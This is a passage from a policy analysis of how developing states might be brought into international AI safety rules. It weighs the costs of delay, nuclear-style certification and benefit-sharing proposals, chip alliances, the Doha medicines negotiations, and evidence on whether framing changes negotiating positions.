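Being denied AI altogether would cost far more than getting it late. On the IMF's high estimate, a region that never got AI would lose 4 per cent of its output every year after the ten-year period, as much each year as a one-year delay would cost in total. This supports Ishaq Dar's decision to warn about gatekeeping instead of the price of tests. However, a testing rule need not lead to denial, and models that anyone can download make complete denial less likely.

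### What it costs to have no standard

Going without a standard has costs too, though they are harder to estimate. Wiaterek and colleagues cite a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost the country about 2.4 per cent of a year's GDP. They also say cybercrime cost African countries 10 per cent of their GDP in 2021, "or $4.12 billion". The percentage and the dollar figure can't both be right, because Africa's GDP was nearly $3 trillion and $4.12 billion is about 0.15 per cent of that.

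The Costa Rican figure allows a rough comparison of the two risks. Delaying all AI by a year would cost 4 per cent of a year's output, so it would break even only if it prevented nearly two such attacks in each country. The short, partial delay in the table would cost 0.25 per cent, so it would break even if it lowered a country's chance of one such attack during the decade by about ten percentage points. It is unknown whether testing could do that. The Costa Rican attackers didn't need frontier AI, and criminals can download untested models.

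Amandeep Singh Gill described a shortage of incident response teams in low-income countries. A country that cannot respond quickly is likely to lose more from each attack, so the shortage suggests that poorer states have more to gain from safer models. However, testing models in California does not provide Malawi with a response team, so a safety standard would address only part of the problem.

People in poor countries also already bear the consequences of AI that has not been tested in their languages, as the example of the Malawian health chatbot showed. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says developing countries can benefit without building the largest models, but must adapt AI to local languages and institutions. Adams and colleagues find that governments recognise the need for AI in local languages but do not require developers to provide it. If no rule requires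 a test in Chichewa, a Malawian hospital can either pay for one itself or use the system untested and learn of its errors when they affect patients.

Without a common standard, exporters also face what António Guterres called a patchwork of incompatible rules. He did not estimate the cost, and the textile study suggests only that it exists for some goods. A common standard could still be expensive for poorer states. On average, developing countries sit on fewer than a third of the technical committees at ISO, the main international standards body. The World Bank cites reports that some large technology companies are hiring consultancies to influence AI standards in countries where the companies have no office. Rules written this way could suit companies that already have large compliance departments.

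### Does safety speed up adoption?

The sums above overstate the cost of delay if safety measures lead people to use AI sooner, as Wiaterek and colleagues expect. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the Geneva Dialogue that "people will not use a technology they do not trust".

So far, people have used AI without waiting for rules. Adams and colleagues report that 53 per cent of the world's population has tried generative AI tools, while countries score an average of 35 out of 100 for governing AI responsibly. Wiaterek and colleagues themselves say public trust in AI is already high across the countries they write about. If so, distrust is unlikely to be holding back adoption there. Schindler and colleagues list weak governance among the barriers in Africa, along with gaps in electricity,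 internet access, skills and investment, but they don't estimate how much adoption would rise with better rules.

The argument may hold better for hospitals, banks and ministries, which are held responsible for a supplier's mistakes. Even for these institutions, Wiaterek and colleagues offer analogies, such as the Kenyan payment service M-PESA, but no measurements of AI adoption before and after a safety rule. They plausibly claim that clear regulation attracts investors, but give no figures for that either.

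Their other example is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power. They blame a failure to consider local risks. Opponents of strict rules could also cite the plant, because a new government abandoned it after it was finished, in 1986, partly over safety, and the country kept paying for it. Safety checks probably cost least before the money has been spent. For example, a ministry that tests a chatbot before signing a national contract can still buy a different one.

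The evidence for adapting AI to local conditions is somewhat better. Schindler and colleagues cite a finding that farmers are 60 per cent more likely to adopt new techniques when advice comes in their own language. This finding is about translation rather than safety testing, but a developer has to make a product work in Chichewa before testing it in Chichewa. The Kenyan clinic study is closer to a safety test because it counted errors. It gives health ministries in other countries a reason to buy such a tool, but it measured what happened to patients and did not track whether anyone else bought the tool.

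## Proposals that trade access to AI for safety commitments

There is little evidence so far that safety rules speed up the use of AI, so that argument alone is unlikely to persuade a sceptical government. Some researchers propose offering such a government markets, chips, models or money in return for accepting the rules. Emmanuel Macron's remark about market access at Bridgetown was a simple version of this idea. Researchers have published more detailed versions since 2023, many of which draw on nuclear technology controls.

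### What the nuclear bargain gave its members

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes the speech as a model for AI because Eisenhower used the American lead in a dangerous technology both to promote its peaceful uses and to limit its risks.

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned Eisenhower's offer into a bargain. Treaty members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear plants. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate on disarmament.

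In Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promised to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for developing areas. They did not specify how much help each country would get or who would provide it.

Most of the IAEA's help has been training, equipment and visiting experts. In the 1990s, scientists eradicated a species of tsetse fly that spreads a deadly cattle disease from Unguja, the main island of Zanzibar, by releasing sterile males. Other projects helped hospitals treat cancer with radiation. In the early 2020s, the agency's fund for this work aimed to collect roughly 90 million euros a year, or about 600,000 euros for each of some 150 countries. That is enough for useful projects but not for a power station, and countries that wanted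 reactors had to buy them from foreign suppliers.

Many developing states considered the bargain unfair. Five states kept weapons that the other members had renounced, and disarmament was slow. The IAEA paid its inspectors out of compulsory dues, while its help for developing states depended on voluntary contributions. The suppliers also changed the terms after India, which had refused to join the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters formed a group to restrict sales, and most developing states had no say in its rules.

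In 2008, at the request of the United States, the same exporters exempted India from their main restriction, allowing it to buy reactors and fuel without giving up its weapons. Indonesia, which had ratified the treaty in 1979, could reasonably ask what it had gained by joining. One benefit was that its neighbours also renounced the bomb, which may be worth more than any technical help.

The treaty appeals to people who work on AI mainly because more than thirty countries operate nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) called the nuclear institutions a template for sharing the benefits of AI widely while keeping the most powerful systems away from bad actors.

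### Trade among certified states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, rely on trade more than aid. They propose an International AI Organization, which would work as follows:

1. Members agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether a state has put the standards into law and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the whole state instead of individual companies.
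3. Certified states ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified state went into making them.
4. They can also refuse to sell chips and models to uncertified states.
5. In the strictest version, a state keeps its own certificate only if it applies these bans.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of treaties. States usually lose some trade when they punish a rule-breaker, so each member would rather leave the punishment to the others. Under this design, a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its access to every certified market. Trager and colleagues admit that if a key state left, others might follow and the strict version might collapse. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think just a few major players could start the scheme and draw others in.

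India would lose a lot by refusing, because it exports roughly $200 billion worth of software and IT services a year, mostly to North America and Europe. Today, the Bangalore recruitment software company has to show that its own product meets EU requirements. Under certification, it could pass every test and still lose its customers because the Indian parliament had not enacted the required law. Exporters would have a strong reason to lobby for that law.

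Joining would also have a drawback, because the licensing rules could apply to much smaller models than the EU's rules on systemic risk. Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example, requiring a licence to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. Falcon 180B, the model from Abu Dhabi, took nearly four times the suggested limit. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, an Indian start-up could reach that limit for about 1.4 million dollars. Regulators would have to adjust the limit over time, possibly downward, since one reason Trager and colleagues give for adjusting it is that algorithms become more efficient.

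Zambia exports little AI, so an import ban would hardly affect it, but it would still need chips and models from certified states. To keep Zambia's costs down, the organisation could inspect companies for it and leave the penalties to the government. Trager and colleagues point to a precedent in aviation. After the UN's aviation agency audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff and help fix a safety problem.

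Companies and governments could cheat in several ways. Data centres would need a licence only above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips, so a company could avoid the licence by splitting a training run between two centres with 900 chips each. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators look at how close together the chips are and how well they are connected. A government could also pass the required law and then ignore it, so the organisation would have to judge results as well as legal texts.

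The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce. Members of the ozone treaty gave up on a similar ban on goods made with CFCs, and a customs officer would find it at least as hard to tell whether someone in an uncertified state had used a local AI model to design a shirt.

Some evidence suggests that economic pressure works. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others as finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. They also use the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which publishes lists of states with weak controls on money laundering, as one of their models. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so these figures are evidence that states changed their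 rules, but not that money laundering fell.

### Benefits for states that join

A safety agreement could reward states for joining rather than threaten to cut off trade. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international collaborative that would offer its members safe AI technology if they regulated AI more strictly or limited its military use. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three possible kinds of reward: resources for building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished models; and a share of the money made from AI.

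The choice between chips, model access and money would matter a great deal to Indonesia. Chips in a Jakarta data centre would keep running for some years after a dispute with the supplier, but they need reliable electricity. Online access to a model is cheaper to provide and could start within days, but the provider could end it within minutes. Money could pay for whatever Indonesia lacks most. Benefits that the provider can withdraw quickly are the most useful for enforcing the agreement, but the riskiest for Indonesia to build an industry on.

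If Indonesia refused such a deal, it would lose only the extra benefits, unless suppliers also cut off ordinary sales. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states, though not in some parts of Ukraine. Companies already sell access to models almost everywhere, so a promise of access adds little unless it brings a lower price or a better model. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that broad market access may sometimes be enough, if high prices do not keep people from using the technology.

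The sums have been small so far. In 2024, the United States announced a partnership that pledged 100 million dollars for AI skills and access in developing countries. That comes to about 750,000 dollars for each country in the Group of 77, not much more than the IAEA's fund aimed to raise per country in a single year.

Dennis and colleagues also hope that sharing would discourage states from racing to build powerful AI. A government sure of a share in the benefits has less reason to rush out a risky model of its own. But they warn that sharing technology could have the opposite effect if it brought a lagging state close enough to the leaders to think it could win. This concern is realistic for India but not for Barbados. Giving India cash instead would not teach it how to build a better model, though it could spend the money on chips.

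A state could also accept the benefits and let a local company train an untested model in secret. Dennis and colleagues suggest that agreements include monitoring to check that development is safe. If the benefit is access over the internet, the provider can see some of what its users do, but not what happens in other data centres.

### Chips from an alliance of suppliers

O'Keefe wants the United States and other democracies to lead an alliance. He told Lawfare that its three pillars would be safety regulation, benefit sharing and non-proliferation. Members would regulate their own AI and share its benefits. Dennis and colleagues add that members would keep high-risk frontier models from states outside the alliance.

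Governments that offer access to AI in exchange for safety commitments would get their leverage from the supply of chips. The United States has needed the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict chip sales to China, because companies there carry out essential steps in chip production or make the machines used in it. If all of these governments required the same safety rules, a buyer that refused would have few suppliers outside China.

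By joining, India would mainly gain a secure supply of chips. The Biden administration's chip rule, since abandoned, offered a rough version of this bargain by letting data centres in India exceed the national cap if they met security conditions. If India refused to join, it could still buy Chinese chips, but probably fewer and slower ones. It might also decide that depending on China was more dangerous than joining.

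A company in a state that refused to join could buy chips through a front company in a member state, or rent computing power there. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) addresses renting, and suggests that access to advanced chips could depend on following common rules for overseeing computing power, coordinated by an international body like the Financial Action Task Force. Development banks might also link funding to participation, which could matter more to Zambia than to India.

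The United States could also require controls inside the chips themselves. It could do this alone, according to STAIR Journal's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, because the most advanced chips all use American technology at some stage of production. If such controls let the supplier disable a chip remotely, the US government could shut down a data centre in Jakarta. This would reverse the arrangement Mia Mottley wanted, in which Barbados would have a kill switch over foreign AI models.

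Early deals of this kind suggest that the United States has used access to technology to reward help against its rivals. They have had little to do with safety testing. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest 1.5 billion dollars in G42, an Emirati AI company that had promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The United States later relaxed its chip curbs on the Emirates after they supported it in the Iran conflict. It might use access the same way in an alliance that was supposed to be about safety.

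### Designs of 2025 and 2026

More recent proposals combine parts of these designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI...* (2025) proposes, among other things, an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The partners would jointly buy a large computing cluster and train a frontier model. People in member states could use the model over the internet, or a licensed company in each state could receive a copy, adapt it and sell access. A local copy would protect a member from losing access, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the model from.

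The paper discusses the global South in a footnote, which makes a moral argument for sharing and cites the Nagoya Protocol, a biodiversity treaty that gives states a share of the benefits from genetic resources they provide, such as rare plants. Most developing states have no equally obvious resource to offer in a deal on AI. The DR Congo has cobalt, but Kenya would mainly offer a promise not to host dangerous AI projects. That promise becomes more valuable as more countries become able to host such projects.

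China-based organisations also cite the nuclear model. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) praises the IAEA for combining strict inspections with technical help, and puts the United Nations at the centre of its plan. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-led the paper, also worked with Trager on the certification proposal, so people on the two sides of this debate talk to each other.

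The World Internet Conference, however, rejects export controls and claims they have not effectively stopped AI from spreading. That claim is hard to reconcile with the usual Chinese complaint that controls keep developing states from getting the technology. If AI spreads anyway, the controls cannot be keeping much of it from these states, though they may still raise prices and cause delays.

It is also unclear who would set up any of these institutions. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) writes that when governments discussed AI at a 2024 UN summit, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, thinks major changes to international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

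### Danger, coercion and broken promises

Sharing AI could spread the dangers that safety rules are meant to reduce. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warned in 2024 that exporting powerful AI even to friendly countries brings risks of theft and of misuse by authoritarian governments. The nuclear record supports this worry. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2012 that peaceful nuclear aid had made recipients more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

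AI may be harder to share safely than nuclear power. Ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb, but the same AI model might help chemists design both medicines and poisons.

Dennis and colleagues reply that some benefits carry little risk, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI tools for development. They also mention tools that make everyone safer, which they compare to the satellite tracking data that the United States shares even with China to prevent collisions. This is a good answer for Malawi, which could use a tested health chatbot without learning to build a frontier model, but it is less satisfying for India, which wants to build one.

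Another objection is that conditions can become coercive. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that existing inequalities and the rivalry between the United States and China already affect who benefits from AI. A supplier could demand support on unrelated issues. It could also forbid a recipient to develop competing models or require it to use one company's cloud services, and Dennis and colleagues warn that such terms would undermine the independence that sharing is supposed to bring.

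The FATF's lists show how hard it is to keep politics out of certification. Pakistan was on its list of states under increased monitoring from 2018 to 2022. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, reportedly told members of his party that the Indian government had helped keep it there. The concerns about Pakistan's controls may still have been justified, but Pakistan had reason to doubt that its rival cared only about money laundering. This history makes Ishaq Dar's later warning about gatekeeping easier to understand.

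One reply is that an offer with conditions is not always a threat. Nobody has forced Indonesia to do anything if it can refuse extra computing power and carry on as before, but suppliers are threatening it if they stop selling it chips it could buy last year. By this test, benefit sharing can be a real offer, while certification and the chip alliance depend partly on threats. A threat may still be justified if the danger is serious enough, but its supporters should not present it as an offer.

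Trager and colleagues also want states without frontier AI to have seats on the organisation's board, so they can help set the conditions. However, they suggest reserving seats for the most advanced AI states too, as the IAEA does for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. India could gain a reserved seat as its AI industry grew, but Zambia would probably have to rely on the other seats.

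World trade law gives developing states some protection against unfair limits on trade in AI. Trager and colleagues believe that it allows import and export limits for safety unless they discriminate arbitrarily or are disguised trade barriers. China has already challenged American chip controls at the World Trade Organization. But the organisation's appeals body has not been able to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the result by appealing. A developing state could therefore spend years on a case without obtaining a remedy.

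The last objection is that suppliers may break their promises. Dennis and colleagues note that a state that has planned around shared benefits could be more vulnerable after losing them than if it had never had them. Suppose Indonesia would have to spend 200 million dollars to meet the conditions, and suppliers promise benefits worth 50 million a year for ten years. If they deliver in full, Indonesia gains 300 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year, starting with the first, that they stop permanently, the expected benefits fall from 500 million to about 293 million, and Indonesia should still join. At 20 per cent, the expected benefits are about 179 million, which is less than the cost, so it should refuse.

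Indonesia has some reason to fear the higher figure, because the Biden chip rule was short-lived. Governments also do not own most frontier models. Chesterman points out that a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it, so a government may promise access that it cannot deliver without their help.

*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls for the G7, a group of rich democracies, to provide "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. Its authors include Robert Trager and researchers from Brazil, India and South Africa. Such a guarantee could copy the ozone treaty's protection for developing states that do not get enough help to comply.

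Suppliers could also hand over the benefits at the start. If Indonesia received a copy of a model's weights, nobody could switch the model off later, but Indonesia could abandon the safety rules and keep the model. Paying in stages from a jointly run fund would protect both sides better. The obvious candidate is the UN's proposed capacity fund, which still had no named donors when the Bridgetown summit ended.

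## What studies show about whether framing changes negotiating positions

Governments work hard on the wording of their offers to developing states, which makes sense only if wording can change what a state will accept. That effect is hard to show because wording, money and power usually change together. The ozone treaty's London package of 1990 combined all three, so we cannot tell whether its sympathetic language would have been enough for China without its fund.

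Outsiders can't tell from a signature whether a state was persuaded. Kenya, for example, might sign a text on AI safety because its government has come to agree with it, because refusing would look bad, or because the text is too vague to require anything.

The talks are also closed. In the introduction to *Negotiating Trade* (2006), John Odell writes that outsiders find it virtually impossible to watch governments negotiate, and that insiders seldom have the freedom or time to publish what they learned. Nobody has numerical data on negotiating tactics. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct the talks from documents and interviews, then ask what else could have produced the same result.

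### How developing states won the Doha declaration

The best-known reconstruction concerns patents on medicines. The World Trade Organization's 1994 TRIPS agreement required members to protect patents. It also allowed governments to issue compulsory licences, which let local companies make patented drugs without the owner's permission, under conditions such as payment to the owner. Governments disagreed about how freely they could use these licences. The disagreement mattered because brand-name HIV treatment cost more than 10,000 dollars per patient a year in 2000, while an Indian company offered a generic version for 350 dollars in early 2001.

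In April 2001, African states asked the WTO for a special session on medicines. *Africa Presses WTO on Drug Patents* (Capdevila, 2001) reports that Zimbabwe's representative, Tadeous Chifamba, said the WTO could not ignore an issue that had "aroused public interest". Virtually all members supported the request, as the developing states noted in a paper reprinted by Third World Network, but this support shows only that members were willing to talk.

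At the session on 20 June, the Africa Group opened its statement with the funeral of Nkosi Johnson, a South African boy who had died of AIDS, before turning to patent law. The drug companies had framed patents as property that others were stealing, but the African states now framed them as something that could keep a dying child from treatment. Oh (2001) reported in *Developing countries call for action on TRIPS at Doha WTO Ministerial Conference* that many members wanted the WTO's ministers to act at their November meeting in Doha.

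The United States and Switzerland replied that TRIPS had no real problem and needed no clarification. By September, 52 developing countries had a draft. They wanted members to declare, without qualification, that the agreement "shall not prevent" governments from protecting public health, according to an advocacy text published by the University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center.

In November, the ministers agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" such measures. "Should" is weaker than "shall", and the ministers also repeated their commitment to TRIPS and recognised that patents matter for developing new medicines. Still, the United States accepted a declaration it had called unnecessary two months earlier.

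### Rival explanations for Doha

Odell and Susan Sell (2006), in *Reframing the issue*, try to explain how a coalition without obvious power made these gains. If the dominant states' preferences had been enough to determine the outcome, they argue, there would have been no declaration, or one that expressed sympathy and left the rules unchanged. Morin and Gold (2010) quote this argument in *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment* and agree that power alone cannot explain the outcome.

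History supports the view that framing changed negotiating positions on drug patents. Many of the same developing states had accepted the patent rules in 1994, and the United States was no weaker in 2001. But the framing was not the only thing that had changed. AIDS had killed millions more people, and generic drugs had become much cheaper. American policy had also begun to shift before the African states went to the WTO. In May 2000, President Clinton issued an order supporting compulsory licences for HIV drugs in sub-Saharan Africa. If framing caused that shift, it came from activists and newspapers rather than diplomats in Geneva.

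Bargaining power is a stronger rival explanation than it first appears. Rich states wanted to launch a new round of trade talks at Doha, and WTO members decide by consensus, so developing states could have blocked it. Morin and Gold reply that governments dealt with medicines in a separate declaration and did not exchange it for any specific concession. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a general threat to block the round could have worked without a specific exchange.

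Chance also helped, because someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians in September and October 2001. As the scare spread in October, the US health secretary threatened to buy generic versions of an antibiotic unless Bayer, which held the patent, lowered its price. That made it awkward for American diplomats to tell Zimbabwe that it didn't need the same freedom. The scare came after the 52 states had written their draft but before the United States accepted the declaration, so the timing fits either explanation.

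The coalition also stayed together, even though American negotiators had offered concessions only to African and very poor states, which might have split it. A summary by The Communication Initiative lists this unity as one of four factors behind the result. Another factor it lists is campaigners' framing of patents as a matter of saving lives, which won over the media in rich countries. The framing may also have helped keep the coalition united, since Brazil and Zimbabwe can agree more easily about saving lives than about the details of patent law.

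The case is good evidence that framing contributed, but it can't show how much. Morin and Gold acknowledge in their own work that it is methodologically impossible to prove clearly that argument won out over material power.

A later dispute suggests that the health framing was not sufficient. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that the WTO waive some patent rules for COVID-19 products. *A Needle in a Haystack?*, a study of human rights language in the waiver talks, credits such language with part of the success at Doha. But *Intellectual Property and the Politics of Public Good in COVID-19*, a content analysis of the waiver debate by Fischer, Vitale and colleagues, describes the resulting agreement as narrow and of little help for access to vaccines. Governments that opposed the waiver could also argue that the freedoms confirmed at Doha already gave poorer states what they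 needed.

### When everyone is trapped

Ministers at Doha put off dealing with one problem, which was that states without drug factories gained little from compulsory licences because TRIPS largely limited these to production for the home market. In August 2003, WTO members agreed on a procedure for exporting drugs made under such licences. Over the next six years, the procedure led to one licence, under which a Canadian company supplied Rwanda with 260,000 packs of HIV medicine. Low use doesn't prove that the procedure was useless, since India was already exporting cheap drugs that were not patented there. But the Canadian company called it "almost a miracle" that Rwanda might get any drugs this way.

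Morin and Gold interviewed 54 people involved, many of whom had expected the procedure to fail. People working with generic drug makers called it a "predictable failure". Fourteen interviewees, including diplomats from rich countries, doubted the motives of developing states' negotiators. One senior negotiator suspected that those states' negotiators cared more about bargaining leverage than about AIDS medicine.

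Morin and Gold think everyone praised a procedure they expected to fail because each side had publicly committed itself to consensus and feared looking like the obstacle. Three-quarters of WTO members could have imposed an interpretation by vote, but no country requested one, even when only the United States was resisting. An agreement that didn't work still protected everyone's reputation. Developing states were under as much pressure as the United States not to look like the obstacle.

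Odell and Sell's more favourable verdict on Doha is compatible with this, because Odell measures gains by comparing the terms of an agreement with the situation before the talks, and leaves out what markets do afterwards. By that measure, developing states won in 2001, but it does not cover whether patients in countries such as Rwanda could then get medicines.

### Turning a reassurance into a claim

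Political scientists call the pressure to act on one's own public words rhetorical entrapment. A state that has praised a goal finds it harder to refuse the steps that follow from it, even if it has not changed its views, because others can point out the contradiction.

The standard case is the European Union's eastward expansion. Several members preferred to offer the former communist countries trade agreements without membership, and those members had more bargaining power than the supporters of expansion. Schimmelfennig (2001) argues in *The Community Trap* that the supporters overcame this disadvantage through what he calls rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments based on shared values. Western governments had for decades described European integration as open to all of Europe's democracies, so once Poland became a democracy, they could hardly refuse it membership without contradicting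 themselves.

Schimmelfennig notes that the EU opened the accession process with ten of these countries in March 1998 but started negotiations with only five. The reluctant member states therefore kept some control over the pace even after they had lost the argument about whether to enlarge.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, used the same method when he challenged the Dutch to say publicly whether they saw no place for Ukraine in the EU, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?* However, The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse* argues that this kind of rhetorical trap deepens the commitment of those already inclined to agree but does not convert sceptics. Scholars also disagree about whether the older theories still apply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a question debated in *Rhetorical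 action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024).

Developing states can use a reassurance about AI in the same way. Suppose Norway says AI safety must include every country, and Kenya then asks it for 20 million dollars for a testing laboratory. Refusing outright would embarrass Norway, but it could offer twenty places on a training course and say it had kept its word. Kenya would have a stronger claim if Norway had named a sum. Developing states could say exactly how far donors fell short of the climate goal of 100 billion dollars a year because the goal set an amount and a deadline. The 2024 resolutions on AI gave them much weaker grounds for such a claim because they set neither.

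The pressure also depends on whether a government still wants to stand by its earlier statements. The United States escaped much of it in 2025 by openly rejecting global governance of AI. China is probably easier to hold to its promises because it presents itself as the champion of developing states. For example, a member of the World AI Cooperation Organization could ask why a body meant to close the AI divide offers courses but no chips.

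The objections that developing states raise first can also limit what they can argue later. If Malawi's government says it can't check health chatbots because it has no laboratory, and a donor then pays for one, Malawi will find it harder to argue that the checks would slow its growth. A donor who wants a safety standard might consider this a good reason to pay for the laboratory.

### What text analysis measures

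Traced cases are detailed but few, whereas computers can compare thousands of speeches. In *The Multifaceted Nature of Global Climate Change Negotiations* (2015), Benjamin Bagozzi applied a topic model to the speeches that national representatives gave in the high-level sessions of UN climate conferences. Such a model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "finance", "transfer" and "technology", and estimates how much of each speech belongs to each group. This let him compare what different kinds of states emphasised. He found that the talks involve several overlapping subjects, so a single division between rich and poor describes them badly.

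This method measures emphasis, which is only part of a negotiating position. Suppose India devotes 10 per cent of one speech to finance and 20 per cent of the next. A new phrase from the donors might have prompted the change, but so might a new fund, an election or a different speechwriter. India might also talk more about finance without accepting any new duty.

Larger collections of speeches still record only what leaders say in public. Alexander Baturo, Niheer Dasandi and Slava Mikhaylov published a set of more than 7,300 General Assembly speeches from 1970 to 2014, which lets researchers follow a country's priorities for decades. But leaders may privately make concessions that they have just refused in a speech.

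The medicines dispute shows how misleading public texts can be. Morin and Gold analysed more than a hundred press releases and open letters by computer. Drug companies used words such as "help" and "humanitarian" more than any other group, including charities, with a Z value of 5.8. A Z value measures how far a count lies from what chance would produce, not the size of the difference between groups, and researchers usually take values above about 2 seriously. But in interviews, many participants talked of "a war" against "an enemy". An analyst who read only the press releases might have concluded that the companies had been persuaded.

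### Experiments on wording and on terms

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording because the researcher changes only the description. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath ran two survey experiments with a combined 1,675 participants. Some participants read the usual justification, that cutting emissions reduces the risks of climate change. Others read about technological innovation and jobs, stronger communities or better health. The new justifications did not reliably raise support for climate policy.

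The study could have missed a small effect. If the participants had been divided evenly among four justifications, each group would have had about 420 people, and a difference of less than roughly 7 percentage points in a yes-or-no answer could easily have been due to chance. A gain of 3 points might still help a negotiator in a close parliamentary vote. But the result is evidence against the idea that a new phrase will win over a large part of the public.

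The terms of an agreement seem to matter more than its framing. Researchers often study these terms with conjoint experiments, in which participants choose between packages whose features vary at random. One package might cost a household $10 a month and include most countries, while another costs $20 and includes only a few. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support.

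Robert Gampfer, Bernauer and Aya Kachi used this method in the United States and Germany in 2014 to study climate funding for poor countries. People were more willing to support the funding when donors and recipients decided together how to spend it and when other rich countries also paid. The finding on joint decisions suggests that giving developing states a vote on the committee need not put off the taxpayers who supply the money. The ozone fund's equal division of seats may have been easier to defend at home than its donors feared.

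Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve reported similar results in 2013 from experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support for a climate agreement fell as its cost to households rose, and was higher when more countries took part and the costs were shared in ways people considered fair. The two sets of experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a government that has to choose between improving its message and reducing the cost to households should probably reduce the cost.

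All of these participants were members of the public, and those in the two conjoint studies lived in rich countries. Diplomats know more than the public, but this matters less than it might seem. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and the public, and found that the two groups responded more alike than political scientists usually assume. Diplomats also follow instructions, which is a stronger reason to doubt that these findings apply to them. A Kenyan diplomat who finds a new argument convincing still has to persuade the government in Nairobi, where the finance ministry will ask about the cost.

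### Studies of AI talks

Research on AI has mostly described the wording of international agreements. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examines texts that governments agreed on in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and NATO. He finds three recurring ideas: AI opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. The 2025 Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence uses similar language, referring to AI's "transformative potential" and the "exponential pace" of its development.

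The idea that AI is inevitable and arriving fast can support either side of the argument about growth. Kenya may want safety rules quickly, or it may want to adopt AI quickly before others get too far ahead. Natorski argues that the shared language makes certain actions seem legitimate, but he doesn't measure whether any government wanted something different before adopting it.

Policies with similar wording can also have different priorities. Okolo and Raji cite research showing that the African Union's AI strategy shares some wording with the EU's AI Act. But the African strategy classifies risks differently, and includes damage to the environment and to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge. African officials may have borrowed useful sentences for their own purposes, so matching phrases are not enough to show that the EU persuaded the African Union.

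The other evidence on AI also doesn't compare governments' positions before and after they encountered a new framing. The count of 128 delegations that mentioned AI in 2026 measures attention, and the ranking of priorities in the submissions before Geneva measures what governments said they wanted at one moment.

Framing experiments on AI have so far produced more evidence about voters than about governments. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave people different descriptions of AI competition with China, then asked their views on military investment and cooperation. Such a study can inform American politicians, but it doesn't show what would persuade Indonesia to accept a testing rule. No published study appears to test whether framing changed any state's negotiating position on AI, or to compare how officials in developing states respond to safety and innovation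 framings.

An experiment on framing would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask officials from several ministries in Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil whether they would accept the same testing rule. Half would read that the rule protects people from dangerous models, and half that it helps local companies win customers. Separately and at random, half would be told that a fund pays for the tests, and half that their own government does. The answers would show how much the wording matters compared with who pays, though officials might be more willing to accept the rule in a survey than in a negotiation.

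The drafts of the New Delhi declaration could provide evidence from a real negotiation. If India published them with the changes each government requested, researchers could check whether Kenya or Indonesia objected to stronger language on safety, and whether either dropped its objection when only the wording changed.

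## Where the comparison with environmental treaties holds and where it fails

António Guterres compared AI with climate change in his last speech to the General Assembly, in September 2026. "They are chapters of the same story, the story of power," he said, and he wanted developing nations to have an equal voice in both, according to The Straits Times.

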